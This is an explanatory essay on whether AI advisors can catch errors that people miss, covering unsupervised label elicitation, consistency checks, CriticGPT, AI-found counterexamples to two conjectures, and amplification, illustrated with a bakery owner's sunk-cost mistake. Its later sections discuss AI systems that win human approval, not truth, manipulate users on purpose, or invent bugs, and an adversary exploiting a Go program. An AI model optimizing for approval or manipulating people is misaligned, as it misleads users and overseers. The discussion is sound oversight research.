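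In one example, a model has to label four statements as true or false: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, and the reverse. Logically, exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labelings. One rates honesty and cheating as more harmless, and another rates lying and correct code as more harmless. In both of these, the labels predict each other poorly. The remaining two are the sensible labeling and its exact reverse. Both are logically consistent, so the choice between them depends on the meaning of "harmless" that the model learned from human text.

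Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | ICM's labels | Comparison | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling truth from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels | 81.9% |
| Checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels | 75.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% with crowdsourced labels | 65.2% |
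| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels | 77.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM nearly matched training on correct labels. On the third, it beat labels from individual crowd workers. But the answer key for that task was the majority vote of four people, so ICM may have avoided individual raters' noise without correcting any mistake that most raters share.

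The blog posts show more clearly that a model can do better than people without their help. Five human annotators guessed the author's gender correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for ICM. The annotators never contradicted themselves by saying that a man wrote post A and then, with the order reversed, that a man wrote post B, so checking their answers for contradictions would have found none of their errors. The model did better because it had already learned, from a vast amount of text, cues that the annotators missed or misread.

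Wen and colleagues also used a scaled-up version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model based on the kind of human labels used in Anthropic's products. The two scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. Human labels for those pairs were therefore largely dispensable. But the scores came from the reward model of another Anthropic product, Claude 4 Opus, so they do not show that either assistant's judgments were correct.

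Later work suggests caution about these results. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the Alpaca task. Label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then collapsed to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as the published ICM results. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several correctly labeled examples, which suggests that the model mainly needed to see the format of the task.

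Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that the comparisons used fewer than 3,000 training examples. With more than ten times as many, training on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points on the math and Alpaca tasks, while the simple methods mostly did not improve. They did not test whether ICM would improve. On TruthfulQA, the rule for deciding which labels were consistent used the correct answers, so some of ICM's success there may come from leaked information.

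### When something stands out more than the truth

ICM finds labels that are consistent with one another, but consistent labels can still reflect the wrong concept. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked ICM to judge which of two poems was better, without telling it about the preference. It did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that ICM can bring out only salient concepts, meaning those the model already uses readily.

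A more worrying case is when the model represents the truth but something else is more salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets of this kind and tested two types of methods on them, those that use no labels and those that learn from correct labels on an easier task. They used a method that needs less compute instead of ICM. It repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM.

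In one dataset, the model had to choose the correct solution to a math problem from two candidates. The researchers added a distraction to one candidate at random. When the distraction was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most of the methods, which are meant to find the truth without relying on human opinion. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

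Another dataset labeled political claims as accurate or inaccurate and as left- or right-leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When Canavan and colleagues asked for accuracy, nearly every method's predictions still matched the political labels better. The exceptions were methods that combined many separate readings of the model's internal activity. Labels for political leaning predict one another, as labels for accuracy do, so a score for coherence alone does not distinguish the two.

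The researchers also tested two other conditions that a real advisor would face. Most reasoning that people want checked is sound, so errors are rare. When at least 99 percent of the computer commands in a training set were safe, most methods became poor at telling safe commands from malicious ones. The best result came from a large model trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. That model ranked a safe command sequence above a malicious one 87 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a smaller model trained the same way. When the researchers mixed math problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer, every method was roughly as confident about the opinions as about the math.

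Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining techniques helped only partly. Some of the datasets are artificial, and better techniques may exist. But the failures would be hard to notice in practice, since people would use these techniques mainly where they have no answer key.

### Mistakes that leave no contradiction

Gorbett and colleagues measured what fraction of the errors shared by two AI models show up as contradictions. They gave models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both contradicts itself, which anyone can see without knowing arithmetic. A model that accepts only the first is just as wrong, but its answers are consistent. The researchers call this error a flip.

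Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ stand for the first and second model accepting both claims, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ for a flip. The chance that both models accept the false claim is then

$$P(A_1,A_2) + P(A_1,F_2) + P(F_1,A_2) + P(F_1,F_2).$$

When nobody knows which claims are true, a shared error is certain only if both models accept both claims in a contradictory pair. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6 percent, while the real rate is 10 percent. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, and the answers look the same as they would if the claim both models accepted were true.

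In their experiments, the share of shared error that contradictions revealed depended heavily on how the models answered, because some models said "yes" to almost everything and so contradicted themselves often. After the researchers corrected for this, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. When they used the models' internal activity instead of their answers, the share was between 5 and 77 percent. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but the contradictions proved only that at least 2 to 11 percent was false.

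A judge that learns to answer such pairs consistently will produce fewer contradictions, but it may do so by flipping its correct answers. Its remaining errors are harder to find, and a low rate of contradiction becomes weaker evidence that it is right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that further analysis of the same answers can't reveal more without an assumption about which claims are true, because swapping the true and false claims in a pair would turn shared knowledge into shared error without changing any answers. Developers face a similar obstacle when they try to find shared errors by comparing raters.

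One of two partial ways around this is to look for claims that a model almost rejected. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two models both accepted and ranked them by how close the models had come to rejecting them. Of the tenth that came closest, 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent of all the claims both models accepted. This ranking needs no labels for the claims it checks, though the researchers had used labeled data to learn how to read the models' internal activity.

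The other is to ask more questions. The proof treats each pair of claims separately, but facts are connected. Someone who believes that 61 is larger than 72 contradicts themselves unless they also deny that 61 is smaller than 70 or that 70 is smaller than 72. As the questions continue, they must either give more false answers or contradict themselves.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) reports some evidence that an AI can find errors by looking for inconsistency. The researchers had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related math problems, either honestly or with deliberately wrong but convincing solutions. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, too small to follow the mathematics, then judged the solutions. When it judged each one separately, it rated the deceptive solutions as more likely. But when the researchers measured how much more likely a group's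 solutions were when judged together than when judged separately, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 wrote the wrong solutions on purpose, so it is unclear whether the method would catch mistakes that people sincerely believe.

### Coherent and false

Philosophers have long objected to the idea that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, because a set of beliefs can be coherent and false. A conspiracy theory, for example, can be free of contradictions. The bakery owner can also make her beliefs consistent without making them true. If asked why she would not buy the same bakery from a stranger, she could answer that she has not put 90,000 dollars into the stranger's bakery. This answer removes the contradiction by treating the sunk-cost fallacy as a principle.

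An experiment with small language models shows how such a system of errors can survive training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that favored neither would give the correct answer 50 percent of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct answer 59 percent. When they all followed the same false rule, it gave 49 percent. The models mostly did not favor the correct answer over a consistent error, though one false rule of a different kind did receive slightly less probability than the correct answer. The models in this comparison were tiny by current standards, with at most 86 million parameters.

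Qiu and colleagues reply that a language model judges whether a belief is coherent with everything it has learned from a vast body of text. A conspiracy theory therefore has to fit with what the model has learned about physics, history and how people keep secrets, and most false systems of belief fail that test. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the way people came to reject slavery because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. The comparison also shows the limit of the reply, since defenders of slavery could resolve the same conflict by denying that the people they enslaved had those rights. Qiu and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether what a model has learned is enough to single out one correct set of beliefs.

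A more modest reply is that contradictions still show where to look for mistakes. Suppose the bakery owner is wrong on 30 percent of questions about her own business but only 10 percent of questions about a stranger's, that the errors are unrelated, and that the right answer is the same in both cases. Her two answers will conflict 34 percent of the time, 27 percent because she is wrong about her own business and 7 percent because she is wrong about the stranger's. A conflict therefore raises the chance that she is wrong about her own business from 30 to 79 percent. That is a good reason to look again at the accounts, even though the conflict doesn't prove which answer is wrong.

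With the same figures, if her errors are unrelated, conflicts will expose 90 percent of her mistakes about her own bakery. If every mistake about a stranger's bakery comes with the same mistake about hers, conflicts will expose only two thirds. If she applied the sunk-cost fallacy to both bakeries in exactly the same way, conflicts would expose none.

### Whose concepts make the labels fit together?

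Two different answers to a sum cannot both be right, whatever anyone believes, although people decide when to apply that rule. Mutual predictability is less independent of human opinion, because its probabilities come from a model of human text. Wen and colleagues credit most of ICM's success to predictability. Removing the logical rules made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, though on Alpaca the method then almost always gave every example the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues found a larger role for logic. They corrected contradictions in a model's first guesses and trained on the result, which worked nearly as well as training on correct labels for the math and Alpaca tasks, but not for TruthfulQA.

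An example by Qiu and colleagues shows where predictability comes from. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent choose mustard or something else for burgers, and ketchup or something else for fries, with each of the four combinations equally common at 17.5 percent. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, since 30 percent is more than 17.5. The pair is coherent because people who choose mayonnaise once tend to choose it again, not because of anything about the food.

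Business judgments can fit together for the same reason. If owners who write "I have already put so much into this" usually then write "I can't stop now," each statement will help a model predict the other. A search for mutually predictable labels could then keep both, and might change a correct label that doesn't fit the pattern.

However, a model can apply a human concept better than people do. For example, people guessed authors' gender less accurately than the model did, even though gender is a human concept. A model that had learned from human text could also mostly separate misconceptions from facts in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. Someone who repeats a misconception usually also accepts that claims should match the evidence, and by that standard the misconception is false. Checking for inconsistency can therefore help correct people who fail to apply their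 own standards, but it helps much less when the standard itself is mistaken.

These two situations are harder to tell apart for moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used ICM to label everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The labels matched the answer key at least 81 percent of the time for all four models tested. The key consisted of crowd workers' opinions, so the result shows that pretrained models have absorbed common moral views without needing further labels. A label that departed from those views counted as an error even if it was right.

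Training on human feedback may also make coherence less useful as a check. Qiu and colleagues used different versions of one model family to measure the coherence of other AI systems' answers, then compared the results with those systems' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. As the measuring models grew larger, the match improved most for versions with pretraining only and least for chat versions trained on human preferences. The comparison covered only eight systems, and the ratings reflect what voters liked, which may differ from what was true. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for people who want advice, because the versions they can talk to have almost always had the further training.

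## Can an AI see what people overlook?

A search for contradictions won't find the bakery owner's mistake if it fits with everything else she believes. She may think that only a loan can raise the cash she needs because she has never heard of sale and leaseback, in which a finance company buys a business's equipment and rents it back. None of her other beliefs would conflict with that mistake. An advisor that has read about sale and leaseback can mention it, and she can then phone a finance company and ask what it would pay for her ovens.

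According to the argument from breadth, an AI advisor can often see what people overlook because no person has read everything it has read. It can supply a fact, a method or a minority view that a particular judge lacks, even if someone wrote each of these down first. This only requires knowledge to be spread unevenly among people, which it plainly is, and the model doesn't have to reason better than they do. Reading cannot supply an idea that nobody has had, but a model may combine ideas that no single person has held together.

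Another argument is that machines search differently from people. A program can spend hours on possibilities that a person would find tedious or hopeless, and so reach a result that appears in no human text. Its independence then comes from where and how long it searches. But a search needs a test of success, and if that test is people's approval, a longer search may only find better ways to win approval.

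### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out errors in computer code. CriticGPT was therefore a product of the process that the circularity argument calls into question. So that they would know where the errors were, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63 percent of cases.

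One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir". It checked whether a file's location began with that name, so it would also have opened files in "safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the flaw. A programmer who has missed it can see it immediately once told.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why the contractors did worse, in what they think is the order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. That order would make persistence more important than breadth of knowledge.

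CriticGPT also checked answers, mostly not about code, that a human rater had marked "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these reviews agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique. The result is still evidence that a critic trained on human feedback can catch errors that human raters miss.

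The critics also invented bugs. According to McAleese and colleagues, models did this much more often than people, and CriticGPT still did it quite often, though much less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

AI systems have become much better at finding bugs since then. In November 2024, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI systems found most of the flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones they had not planted. Such systems can confirm that a bug is real, without relying on anyone's opinion, by running the program and producing an input that crashes it.

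### When models and annotators disagree

Researchers usually score a model by comparing its answers with labels from human annotators, so every disagreement counts as the model's error. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, checked whether this was fair. Their models had to say whether a sentence was an argument for a claim, an argument against it, or no argument at all. The researchers took 200 sentences about the minimum wage and reviewed those on which either of two models disagreed with the annotators:

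| Model | Disagreements | Annotators wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 10 | 21 | 4 |

The models were wrong more often than the annotators, but a large share of the answers counted as model errors were correct. GPT-4o did better partly because it was more cautious, often answering "no argument" about sentences that, out of context, did not clearly support either side.

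Crediting GPT-4o with the 13 sentences that the annotators got wrong would raise its accuracy from 84.5 to 91 percent. Pietroń and colleagues warn against this because they did not review the sentences on which the model and the annotators agreed, and a review of disagreements cannot find mistakes that both made. They suspect that such mistakes are very rare, since those sentences are probably easier. But if both were wrong about just 5 percent of the 169 sentences on which they agreed, GPT-4o would have about eight more errors, and its real accuracy would be about 87 percent.

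Errors are harder to confirm when the task is to spot moral language, such as an appeal to fairness or loyalty. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three models with nearly 700 annotators on social media posts and news. On average, people missed 52.7 percent of the moral language and the models missed 19.4 percent. The models raised false alarms on 16.1 percent of the texts without such language, and people on 10.1 percent. If 100 texts in 1,000 appealed to fairness, a model with these rates would miss 19 and raise 145 false alarms, while a person would miss 53 and raise 91. The model would find more of the appeals but make more mistakes in total, 164 compared with 144.

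Skorski and Landowska had no independent set of correct labels, so they estimated them from the annotators' labels, giving more weight to annotators who seemed reliable. If all the annotators missed something, a model that detected it would usually be counted as wrong. To look for such cases, the researchers showed an outside expert a selection of posts in which a model had identified much more moral language than the annotators had. The expert agreed with the model on most of them, but one expert's view of selected posts is not enough to establish that models detect what people overlook. One post asked whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator found any moral language in it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 labelled it as expressing concerns about harm, fairness and authority. Readers will disagree about whether the annotators overlooked these concerns or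 the model read too much into the post.

People sometimes notice problems that models overlook. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, a specific person or an unspecified person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for a majority vote of the 48 people with some background in language and 95.7 percent for the best individual. But the instructions listed "everyone" as plural, although another rule suggested that it was generic. Models tended to apply the instructions as written. Many people did not, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories.

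The answer key had counted those people as wrong. Accepting their answers raised the better annotators' average score only from 78.5 to 79.7 percent, so the flaw explains little of the models' lead. But it shows that an advisor can score well by repeating a mistake in its instructions.

### Two conjectures refuted in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had believed for decades. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right scale gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better: for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

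Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a version in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. The factor $n^{\varepsilon}$ then reaches 2 only when the number of points has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits, so nobody could have noticed the error by drawing points.

OpenAI says the prevailing belief since Erdős's original work has favored the square grid. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. The model had learned from text by people who shared this belief. Yet Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that the model spent most of its written reasoning trying to build a counterexample. At least in this case, a belief common in the training text did not stop a model from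 looking for evidence against it.

Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the construction. Someone had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to refute a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, expect his grid to generalize to other number systems, and know enough of an advanced branch of number theory to complete the construction. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would meet all four, as the model did.

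Broad knowledge and search both seem to have contributed. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools already existed, although applying them to this problem appears to be new. But knowing the tools was not enough. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and had considered using increasingly complex number systems, but he found the idea intimidating and did not get far. Will Sawin points out that the most natural generalization of the grid gives the same result in every number system, so a person who tried it would see no reason to continue.

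Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But they had no particular reason to assemble or to look. On this view, people could have matched the model's knowledge by pooling their own. Wood also warns that one success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

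The second refutation depended more on search. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in its general form in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Suppose a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, which guarantees that the map never merges points that are very close together. According to the conjecture, the map then never merges any points at all, and another polynomial map can reverse it. Alpöge's counterexample is

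$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For the first point, $x$ and $y$ are zero, so almost every term vanishes. For the second, the top line comes to $-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$, and the other two lines are zero. Confirming the determinant takes longer but is routine. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result within about a day, using the proof-checking program Isabelle.

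Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant of a map like this could have more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, all of which have to cancel. Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find it. An article in Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, contrasts the discovery with results in which AI combined ideas from different fields. Here, the difficulty seems to have been finding a good way to search an enormous space of possible maps. When the article appeared, Alpöge had not published details of how he prompted the model.

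The route was not beyond human reach either. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, describes how someone could have found essentially the same map with elementary algebra. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985. He started from the fact that no component of a reversible polynomial map can be factored, and chose a simple third component that can be:

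$$x + x^2y + x^3z = x(1 + xy + x^2z).$$

He then looked for two other components that contain $z$ only to the first power. That makes the determinant a quadratic in $z$, so the coefficients of $z^2$ and $z$ must vanish and the rest must be constant. By taking the simplest option at each step, he found a counterexample. But he already knew that one existed and what its third component looked like. Even then, he at first dismissed the still simpler $x + x^2y$ as too much to hope for, and later found that it works too.

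For a few days, people knew that the counterexample was right but not why it worked. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation, which came four days after the announcement. Several tangent lines of a curve can pass through the same point, and the map uses such crossings to send several inputs to one output. Inputs that would otherwise merge escape to infinity, which the conjecture's condition on the determinant does not rule out. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.

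It is less clear what mathematicians had expected about the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens mentions that the eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner had published or announced proofs that contained subtle errors. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude said they were divided, but it denied that anyone had found a counterexample, because its training text came from before the discovery. A model that can refute a conjecture when someone sets it to work on the problem may still repeat the accepted view when someone simply asks about it. Likewise, the bakery owner may learn more by asking her advisor to find flaws in her plan than by asking whether it is sound.

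### Learning Go without human games

Some programs have learned without human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, playing random moves, and improved by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered many opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Because it had not trained on human games, the fact that it kept a traditional move is much better evidence for that move than a language model's agreement would be.

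Human Go players learned from superhuman programs such as AlphaGo. Professionals had long thought it a mistake to invade a corner very early in the game, because doing so strengthens the opponent elsewhere, but the early invasion became common after AlphaGo. In 2023, a team led by Minkyu Shin reported on 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. A Go program judged the moves, so part of the improvement may be that people now play more like programs. But players can also test a new move by seeing whether it helps them win.

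A program that learns without human examples can still have blind spots. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play, and it won more than 97 percent of its games. The opponent let KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's stones in turn, and KataGo did not defend them until it was too late. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. Other self-play programs had the same weakness, so their errors were correlated with each other's, though largely independent of people's.

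Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won. An advisor has no comparable rule for judging whether it has given the bakery owner good advice, so it cannot learn to advise her by playing against itself.

### When an error is hard to recognize

In the clearest of these cases, people could recognize the error once someone pointed it out. They could see that "safedir2" would pass the test, or work out where two points go. An advisor's breadth is much less useful if the person cannot tell its good objections from its bad ones.

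Suppose a person gets 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong. An advisor objects to 80 of those wrong answers, but also to 180 of the right ones. The person considers each objection and changes the answer if it seems sound:

| Objections judged correctly | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 72 | 18 | 46 |
| 70% | 56 | 54 | 98 |
| 50% | 40 | 90 | 150 |

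At 70 percent, the advisor hardly helps, even though it has found four fifths of the person's errors. At 50 percent, the person would do better without it.

Even in mathematics, recognizing a correct result can be difficult. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that Alpöge's map merges two points, but checking the unit distance proof took specialists. Victor Wang, another mathematician who wrote about that proof, says that checking it went fairly smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Proof-checking programs reduce this danger, though someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

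The advisor's answers to the bakery owner range from easy to nearly impossible to check. She can find out in a day whether a finance company will buy her ovens. She can check a forecast of next year's sales only after she has decided about the loan. If the advisor tells her that keeping the bakery open is not worth two more years of her life, no document or later event will show that the advisor was right, so she may have to take its word.

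The difficulty of recognizing errors also affects how we should read the record of errors that AI has found, because that record can include only what people come to accept as errors. If nobody recognized the sunk-cost fallacy, a study of business advice would mark an advisor down for telling the owner to ignore the 90,000 dollars already spent.

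## Does AI assistance correct a flawed human judge or magnify the flaws?

AI might also help people tell an advisor's good objections from its bad ones. Researchers have proposed giving human judges AI assistants, or having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, so that people can assess answers they could not assess alone. Models trained on these better judgments should pick up fewer human mistakes. But a person still makes some of the decisions in each scheme, and the scheme may repeat that person's mistakes many times.

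### Splitting a question among assistants

Amplification means improving a person's judgment by giving that person AI assistants, then training a new AI on the improved judgments. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the example of the diamond in the vault, proposed it in 2018 with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. Each cycle works as follows:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
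2. AI assistants answer the parts.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new model to imitate the combined answers, so that it can give them directly.
5. The new model replaces the assistants, and the cycle starts again.

A trainer working on the bakery owner's question about the loan might ask his five assistants how large the repayments are, how sales in an ordinary month compare with December's, what clause 14 puts at risk, what a finance company would pay for the ovens, and how much money would be wasted if the bakery closed. In the first cycle, the assistants are ordinary models. If the imitation works, each assistant in the second cycle is as good as the trainer with five assistants, so he can give it harder parts of the question. After three cycles, the model imitates the result of answering 155 smaller questions (5 + 25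 + 125), although nobody has had to work through them all for a single case.

Small errors add up in such a system. Suppose an answer depends on ten parts, each assistant is right 95 percent of the time, and one wrong part spoils the whole. All ten parts are then right only 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10}$). One remedy is a majority vote among three assistants on each part. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 99.3 percent of the time on each part, and all ten parts are right 93 percent of the time. If the three assistants always make the same mistakes, all ten parts are still right only 60 percent of the time.

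| Answers to each part | Unrelated errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Majority of 3 | 93% | 76% | 60% |
| Majority of 999 | Nearly 100% | 78% | 60% |

In the middle column, each assistant makes half of its mistakes together with all the others. The first two extra assistants provide almost all the benefit, and the next 996 add two percentage points. Real AI models share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

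Supporters of amplification reply that it could spend nearly all its effort on avoiding errors, for example by having separate teams of assistants try different approaches and criticize each other. This does work on scattered errors. If each of the ten parts depends on ten smaller ones, using a majority vote of five instead of three raises the chance of getting all 100 right from 48 to 89 percent.

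More assistants can't correct a mistake in how the person splits the question or combines the answers. The trainer's last question was how much money would be wasted if the bakery closed. The assistants might reply that the owner has spent $90,000 on ovens and a lease, and the trainer might count this as a reason to borrow. Every answer would be right, but the verdict would still rest on the sunk-cost fallacy. The new model would learn to ask the same question and misuse the answer the same way, and the next cycle would build on that mistake.

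Amplification can also help the trainer correct his judgment, because he can ask an assistant whether any of his reasons should not count. A trainer who sees nothing wrong with his reasons is unlikely to ask, so developers would do better to make the question a fixed part of the procedure, though it will only help if he accepts the answer.

### Human judgment in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote four of the posts listed in the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* index, raises a broader version of this worry. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems, since people also acquired their judgment in a narrow range of situations. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small range of possible situations and badly in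 much of what lies outside it.

One of his examples is a computer game in which a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether she saves it first, whether she plans to resume it, or whether identical creatures live in another copy? People's gut feelings developed in a world without such choices. Refusing to shut anything down is also risky, because keeping the game running might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

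An AI that sincerely tries to help people could make these weaknesses worse. It could put them in new situations faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer them pleasures harder to resist than today's games and social media. While trying to learn what they want, it could in effect search for whatever they wrongly approve of. If they asked for moral arguments, it might produce some that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

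Other people's AIs could also manipulate users on purpose, and Dai thinks they would have an advantage. Developers can easily measure whether an attempt to change someone's mind has worked, so they can easily train an AI to do it. Training an AI to protect people is harder because nobody has a clear test for separating manipulation from useful information.

Dai concludes that designers should not assume people are safe and then try to show that a human-AI team is safe too. He also sees AI as a chance to improve human judgment, for instance by supporting moral and philosophical reflection.

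He raises a more specific problem for amplification. A good translator knows things about a language that she can't put into words and can use only when she sees a whole sentence in context. A system that splits the sentence into fragments may lose that knowledge. Amplification relies on a trainer's sense of what it means to be helpful and leave the user in control, and it could lose that in the same way. Splitting questions into small, simple parts may protect the trainer from being confused or manipulated, but it may also keep him from using his best judgment.

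### Trainers and users

Christiano replied that people play two roles in amplification, and that their failings need different remedies in each. In one role, they train the system by teaching it what it means to help someone. Developers can train these people to make fewer mistakes, but he expects most mistakes to remain, so developers can also design the system to tolerate them. A good enough theory of helpful reasoning might one day make human trainers unnecessary.

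People also use the finished system, and developers can't replace these users with carefully trained supervisors. For users, Christiano instead suggests research on how to deliberate well and on what corrupts people's values, AIs that are better at helping people work out what they want, and institutions and default settings that reduce harmful pressure. Another possibility is to give very wise people more influence over what happens.

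In the bakery example, developers can stop using a trainer who falls for the sunk-cost fallacy, or have someone else check his work. They can't do either with the owner, because the bakery and the debt are hers. This distinction shows where to apply each remedy, but it doesn't resolve Dai's worry about users. An AI trained without any errors could still help the owner do what she mistakenly wants, perhaps more quickly.

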